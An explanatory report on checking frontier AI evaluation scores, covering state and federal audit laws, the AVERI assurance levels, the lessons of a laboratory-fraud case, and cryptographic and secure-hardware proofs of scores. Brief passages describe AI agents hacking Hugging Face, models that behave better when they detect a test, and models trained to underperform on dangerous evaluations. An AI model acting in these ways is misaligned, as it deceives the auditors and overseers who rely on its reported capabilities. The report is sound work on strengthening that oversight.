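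OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that report and did not check its claims, so METR's involvement is no evidence that OpenAI's account is accurate. One reader of the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB is the federal board that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR made a similar request, asking for outside experts to lead or review such investigations, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

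### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of the law resembles California's SB 53, including the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The main difference is the independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

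The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency. That section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit should extend to evaluation results. An auditor of the invented company that reported 55% on a biological-weapons test would have reason to ask for the logs and might find that the true figure was 61%.

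It is less clear how thorough the audit must be. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few of these are specific to frontier AI. An auditor could plausibly meet these requirements by checking that a safety framework and a system card exist and interviewing the people responsible, without recalculating any scores.

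The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor the right to run the model.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report must disclose the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and staff, and the lead auditor must sign it.

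Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act entitles those officials only to a redacted copy, even if they ask for the report. A developer might therefore black out the log entries that an investigator most needs, if it can justify this as protecting trade secrets, security or public safety.

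As in California, the ban on false statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. The ban covers developers and doesn't mention auditors. An auditor who knowingly signed a false report would more likely face a fraud charge or a lawsuit under other laws.

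### Two kinds of federal check

The federal proposal began in June 2026 in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the head of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have licensed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Large developers would have had to hire one to audit their compliance and assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The IVOs would have reported their audits to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the audits and to the amount of data developers would have to share.

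On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moves licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and creates two separate checks:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
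| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the act's rules on frameworks, reports and false statements? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
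| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary materials, staff and systems |
| First recipient of the report | Developer | Developer | Developer and government at the same time |

Unlike Illinois's audit, the compliance audit covers only whether the developer followed its own framework. A false score in a transparency report would fall outside it unless the framework promised accurate reporting or relied on that score.

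The IVO's assessment is much harder for a developer to control. The IVO sends its report directly to the Under Secretary, and its lead official must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If the IVO later finds that the developer's response to the government has become inaccurate or misleading, it must report this within a week. The government can read the unredacted report, challenge excessive redactions in the public version, and order another assessment to reproduce the findings.

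But an IVO's main task is to judge risk. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether it does. King defends this flexibility on the grounds that fixed technical standards would go out of date (*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group). Fathom, an advocacy group, expects competing IVOs to keep improving their methods. They could also compete by being lenient, although the Under Secretary could revoke the licence of an IVO that missed a serious failure.

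The bill also prohibits developers from *knowingly* making inaccurate statements or conveying a false impression in their transparency reports. This ban is narrower than the state bans, which also apply to blog posts and interviews and can cover carelessness. But the inaccuracy need not be material, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If a court treated a false score as a continuing violation, leaving it online for 90 days could cost the developer up to $90 million.

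IVOs may not knowingly make material misrepresentations either. The section sets no fine for this, but an IVO that does it could lose its licence, and lying in a report to the government might be a crime under the federal false-statements law. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, but with this much, a careless IVO has little to fear except losing its licence.

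### After the midterm elections

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees and was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it would need to be reintroduced under a new number.

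The changes also concern preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post that welcomes the bill, the June draft would have broadly overridden state laws on AI development, and the July bill limited this to three functions. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the aim as one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. That standard would probably have displaced Illinois's audits. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only less stringent state laws.

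The patchwork argument has some merit, since without preemption a developer could need one audit under Illinois law and another under federal law. But the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that complying with all three shouldn't cost a large developer much more than complying with one. Preemption could also leave a gap, because an IVO's first assessment could come as late as a year after the regulations are issued and the IVO is licensed.

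The new test could be hard to apply to false results. California's ban covers more statements and requires less proof about the speaker's state of mind, but the federal fine could be far larger. A court would have to decide which is more stringent, unless Congress specified how to compare them.

### Registries, legal protection and a voluntary accord

As drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and let the public report auditors' misconduct. That would have helped customers find out who had signed a report and whether anyone had complained about the auditor. But the bill would not have required any developer to hire an auditor, and California's SB 53 doesn't either.

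SB 813, introduced the same year, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. The original version gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This defence would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but an equally strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators have since revised both bills, so anyone citing them should check the latest text and what happened to the bills in the 2026 session.

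President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord includes a promise to use an external auditor, and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. Nobody can sue to enforce the accord, though a company that advertised its compliance and then skipped the audit might be liable for deceptive advertising.

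### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Outsiders learn little from an announcement that a company has been audited unless they know what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make this clear. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. His co-authors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers and might gain work from mandatory audits.

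| Level | Time | Main evidence | What it could catch | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Access to several model versions, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to models, samples of logs, computing records, and interviews across the company | Errors in internal evaluations that the auditor repeats, and practices that depart from policy | Early to mid-2026 |
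| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and internal safety communications | Undisclosed training and changes in a model's behaviour | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate, organised deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assume that significant investment began soon after the paper appeared in January. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with AAL-1 and the leading ones to move to AAL-2 soon. They acknowledge that both levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud.

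Suppose the invented company's system card reports 40 evaluations, including the one an employee falsified by deleting four of ten runs. An AAL-1 auditor would largely take the company's word for the results. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat eight evaluations chosen at random, which gives a 20% chance of including the falsified one.

Even then, a rerun would probably not expose it because scores vary too much between runs, which is also why a rerun by the Commission might not. An auditor who objected only to gaps of about 9 points or more would catch the false score roughly one time in five, so the overall chance of detection would be about 4%. If the auditor instead asked for all ten logs behind each of the eight evaluations, the four missing logs would be obvious, and the chance would rise to 20%. It would be best to request the logs behind every score that decides whether a model needs extra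 safeguards. There may be only a few such scores, and the company could then hide the deletion only by forging logs too.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product and misses a riskier internal model, so they want auditors to examine the whole company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe another danger, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could mislead an auditor even if the auditor has full access and the client is honest.

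The Decoder reports that AVERI expects demand from business customers and insurers, as well as legislation, to push developers towards audits.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the FDA's answer

Outside testing can also fail because the tester lies. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), based near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and household chemicals on animals for their manufacturers. By some estimates it did more than a third of such testing in the United States. In 1976 an FDA scientist noticed suspicious data in one of its drug studies. Investigators then found invented results and records that concealed the deaths of test animals. The Environmental Protection Agency later judged that roughly three quarters of the important IBT studies it reviewed were invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

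Regulators had relied on IBT's reports without routinely checking them against the laboratory's records. The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice rules, finalised in 1978 and now in 21 CFR Part 58. The rules apply to laboratory and animal safety studies that support applications to the agency, whether a manufacturer or a contractor does the work.

The rules on *raw data* would transfer most easily to AI. Laboratories must record data promptly, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. Laboratories must also keep the data for a set period, often two years after approval or five years after submission. They must normally keep data for two years even if the study is never submitted to the FDA. An AI developer could store logs of every run, including failed and excluded ones, at little cost. After the Hugging Face attack,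 it should also store them where its models can't alter them.

Each laboratory also needs a *quality assurance unit*, whose members don't work on the studies they check. The unit keeps a master list of all studies, inspects them in progress, compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement of its inspection dates. The FDA normally doesn't demand the unit's findings, so that staff can be candid about problems. This could work well at a frontier developer. If the master list showed ten runs and a report contained only six, a colleague could ask why before publication instead of a year later.

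*Inspection* is harder to replicate because it needs a regulator. The FDA can enter a laboratory and copy its records, and if the laboratory refuses, the agency won't consider its studies. Illinois leaves inspection to a private auditor.

*Disqualification* is the hardest to transfer. The FDA can refuse to rely on a laboratory's studies if the laboratory's violations undermined the validity of those studies and milder measures wouldn't be enough. This is a serious threat because drug companies need FDA approval, whereas American developers can release most AI models without anyone's approval. Licensing auditors would partly substitute for disqualification, since an IVO that lost its licence could no longer conduct audits. A government agency could also refuse to buy models from a developer with falsified evaluations.

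Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee that a study is well designed. A laboratory can follow every rule and still test too few animals to detect a danger, just as a developer can keep perfect logs of a flawed benchmark.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

Like IBT's customers, an AI auditor's customers will want their products to pass. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client to win next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to disclose their funding and demonstrate independence from the AI industry, but independence may be difficult to demonstrate when the industry pays their fees.

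The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment with environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation falsely as compliance, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. But a regulator could easily make all the same changes for AI audits by collecting a fee from developers, using it to pay auditors it chooses itself, and rechecking some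 of their results.

Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for an auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Waiting periods would worsen the shortage of auditors, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked at the companies they would audit. The FRONTIER Act allows IVOs to subcontract specialist work, and it delays the duty to hire an IVO until a licensed one has spare capacity. If only two or three qualify, the government may hesitate to revoke a licence, because the others might be unable to take on the extra work.

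Some evidence is also classified. Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, for instance, may involve government secrets, and an auditor without a security clearance can't check the answers. Clearances can take months and are generally unavailable to foreigners, who make up a large part of the field. An auditor could hire a few cleared specialists, or a government laboratory could check those tests and send the auditor a signed conclusion.

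Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in late 2026 and funds it itself, which avoids the question of who pays the auditor. No developer commissions the work, so none can use a contract to choose the questions or block the results. But Gray Swan has its own commercial interests, because developers have used its security tests and the tracker advertises its skills. Funding the tracker also gives it no right to inspect a company's internal operations. It can show that a released model is less secure than the developer claims, but it can't find out whether someone deleted four runs before the model's launch.

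## Proving with cryptography or secure hardware that a score is real

To check a score, an auditor usually has to see the model, the test questions or the logs, and developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse access. Cryptography and secure hardware can let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular score while keeping the model and the questions secret. These methods have improved quickly, but nobody seems to use them yet for the scores in system cards.

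### Four building blocks

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one of a model's billions of weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A *commitment* fixes a secret without revealing it. A company hashes its score together with a long random number, publishes the hash, and reveals the score and the number later. If it hashed the score alone, anyone could hash every score from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The company can't switch to another score, because it couldn't find a number that made the new score match the published hash.

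A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement might be "the weights with this hash gave this answer to this question". Checking such a proof can take far less work than running the model, because random spot checks are very powerful in algebra. Much of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a company claims that two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*. Repeating the calculation the standard way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

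$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes only three million. If both sides do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for the primes some proof systems use. This check hides nothing by itself. Zero-knowledge systems combine random checks with commitments and mask the secret values.

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. The machine's owner can't normally read or change what runs inside it. The processor can also sign a statement of what software it loaded, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone relying on an enclave has to trust the hardware maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof mainly requires trust in the mathematics and the software that checks it.

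### Proving a score with zkSNARKs

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built an early system for proving the scores of many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the developer. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
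2. It runs the model on a benchmark in the ordinary way and saves the questions and answers.
3. It makes a proof for each answer, which includes the hash of the weights, and bundles the proofs with the score.
4. Later, a customer who doubts one of the product's answers can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

A simple bundle of proofs reveals all the model's answers. To hide them, the developer can make another proof that checks the bundled proofs and reveals only the score, but this takes more computation.

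| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

Proving time depends on how many operations a model performs, so nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as the larger image generator. NanoGPT also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Because a language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates, a 120-question test with one-token answers would take about 93 hours to prove per run, though several computers could share the work. South and colleagues called their system "extremely slow" and did not claim it could handle frontier models.

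Customers can use the challenges in step 4 to catch a swapped model without checking every reply. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the proof shows only that the original model can produce the reply, not that it did. Two models will often give the same one-letter answer, so customers should challenge longer replies.

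### Faster proofs

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor (GPU). A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model.

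At FlashProve's speed, proving one run of a 120-question test would take about 19 minutes if every question filled the 1,024-token limit. By default, each proof checks a single token of the reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Because of the token limit, FlashProve can't yet cover tests in which a model reasons at length or works as an agent. Making the proofs also takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text.

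A more basic problem is that FlashProve proves the output of a modified model. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, where tiny rounding differences between machines can change a word and everything after it. FlashProve uses a version that calculates with integers and always chooses the most likely token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version's choices at every position. A proven score therefore applies to the integer version, and customers would have to use that version for the proof to cover their product.

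*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers longer replies. It proves 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 6.4 cents, and can include random sampling. Ten runs of the 120-question test at that length would cost about $77 and take 31 hours. Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks, but a difference that small could still move a model across a 60% threshold. Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open models.

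*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove ordinary floating-point replies, including those that use random sampling and hidden prompts. That would solve the mismatch between the tested and served versions, but the paper is a single-author preprint, and one of its main results took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Developers can save time by proving only samples of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a full calculation by Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system to prove all of it. However, the proof is larger, and the guarantee is weaker because a sample can miss a small alteration. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run.

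### Running the test in sealed hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave instead. Their design lets an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the test. Each side first checks the enclave's signed statement to confirm that it is running the agreed public software, then sends it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test, calculates one overall result, and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model in another enclave, each answer comes with a signature that links it to the audited model.

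The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. It ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (harmful conversations).

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
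| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, inference in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as inference on a GPU. They give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that processor. They expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

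The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a version compressed to 4-bit weights, which probably explains part of the lower MMLU score. The enclave can also do the compression itself and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the full model, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally capable. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a score 7.5 points too low could make the full model look safer than it is.

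The design also depends on trusting Amazon, which supplies the hardware and runs the cloud. An audit of Anthropic would therefore rely on one of its largest investors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust, although a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model and the questions.

Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. NVIDIA's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a summary by the consultancy noze. A developer that owns the machine has plenty of time for a physical attack, so running the test on someone else's computers would be safer.

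### From commitment to customer

Suppose that the invented company, whose model scored 61% on a biological-weapons test, had used an enclave. (The hashes are invented and shortened.)

1. The company publishes 7c1e…, the hash of the model's weights. A government institute that holds the sealed questions publishes b20f…, a commitment to the questions and answer key. The two agree on a settings file with the hash e94a…, which specifies ten runs with the safety filter off and a mean over all ten.
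2. The enclave loads the encrypted files and stops if a hash doesn't match. Otherwise it runs the test ten times and calculates the mean.
3. It signs a single statement: model 7c1e…, test b20f…, settings e94a…, mean score 61%. The company publishes this in its system card.
4. A bank checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key. When it uses the product, each answer arrives with a signed model hash. If that hash is 7c1e…, the bank is using the weights that the company tested. If it is 91d3…, the bank is using different ones.

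An employee who changed 61% to 55% would invalidate the signature. Deleting the four highest runs would not work either, because the sealed software averages all ten. With open weights, customers can do the last check without an enclave by hashing their own download. This would have exposed the Maverick substitution immediately.

Even a harmless update changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't prove bad faith. The company would have to test the new version or state that the score applies to the old one.

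A matching hash can also be misleading, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover hidden prompts or filters. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic invisibly changed how its Claude Fable model handled some requests about developing frontier language models. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to another model. To detect hidden changes, the bank would also need a signed hash of the product's prompts and filters. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) does part of this by using secure hardware to prove that a particular safety filter was running.

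### A true signature on a misleading score

| Kind of misreporting | Does the signed result stop it? |
|---|---|
| Changing the score afterwards | Yes |
| Leaving runs out of the average | Yes, if the sealed software calculates the average |
| Serving a different model | Yes, if customers check the hash |
| Training on the test questions | Only if the developer has never had them |
| Repeating the whole test and publishing the best score | No |
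| Withholding a bad result | No |
| Choosing a poor test | No |
| Making little effort to draw out a capability | No |

The company could run the same test with its safety filter on, score 45% and get a valid signature. It could also use a clumsy prompt, or train the model to do badly on dangerous questions. The settings file would help an expert notice the filter or the prompt, but a less careful reader might trust the result more because of the signature. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a bad model to do well on a benchmark and then honestly serve that same model.

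Human graders and comparison groups are also outside the enclave. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that judges commit to their verdicts before they learn which model they are judging, with a blockchain as the public record. This would stop a judge from changing a verdict after seeing the model's name, but not from judging carelessly.

### A public log of every started run

Unpublished runs are the easiest of these gaps to narrow. Before each run, the enclave would add an entry to a public log with the time and the hashes of the model, test and settings. It would add the result at the end. Each entry *e*<sub>i</sub> also goes into a running hash:

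$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Removing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who saved a recent hash would notice. Outsiders need to save these hashes because otherwise the company could rebuild the whole chain without being noticed.

Most importantly, the institute should release the key to the questions only after the log shows that a run has started. Otherwise the developer could run the test first and log it only if it liked the score. With this rule, a developer that tried 27 variants and published the best would leave 27 entries under the same test hash. It also couldn't hide a run by stopping it halfway, because the log would still contain an entry with no result.

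As with preregistration, a developer that has its own copy of the questions could still practice on them beforehand, so the log gives little protection against this on public benchmarks.

Storage would cost almost nothing. At 500 bytes per entry, 10,000 runs a day would take up less than 2 gigabytes a year. Secure hardware is the larger expense. If a long agent evaluation costs $100,000 on ordinary GPUs, a fivefold increase would add $400,000. Rivals would also be able to tell from the log when a new model was nearly ready. A developer could reveal less by publishing only commitments until the release, though the number of entries would still be visible. Someone would also have to investigate unfinished runs, because the log can't distinguish a software crash from a run stopped deliberately to hide a poor score.

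Two proposals come close to such a log. *Safety cases we can check together 2*, a post on LessWrong, suggests permanently recording system-card tests from inside secure hardware and holding the model in escrow, so that people can check it years later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests that developers commit every saved version of a model, and the software around it, to at least one independent body. That would also help an investigator identify which versions a developer had not tested.

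### Who uses these methods

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to publish evaluation scores with a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's signature. According to Ticong, Anthropic labels FlashProve an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. Anthropic has also studied enclaves, but its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents them as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

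Help Net Security points out that outside evaluators can't currently confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. In August OPAQUE (2026), which sells secure computing, announced TRACE, an open standard for signed records of what AI software ran, with AMD and Intel among its partners. TRACE is not specific to evaluations, but an evaluator could adapt it.

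None of the main AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU appears to require these methods. Schnabl and colleagues want future legislation to endorse them, partly because developers would then bear more of the cost of audits.

Legislators could start by requiring developers to hash their evaluation logs every day and deposit the hash with a regulator, which would be much cheaper. A developer could still falsify a log before depositing its hash. But if a court or the European Commission later demanded the logs, the developer would have to hand over files that matched the hash, so it couldn't delete runs after learning of the investigation.
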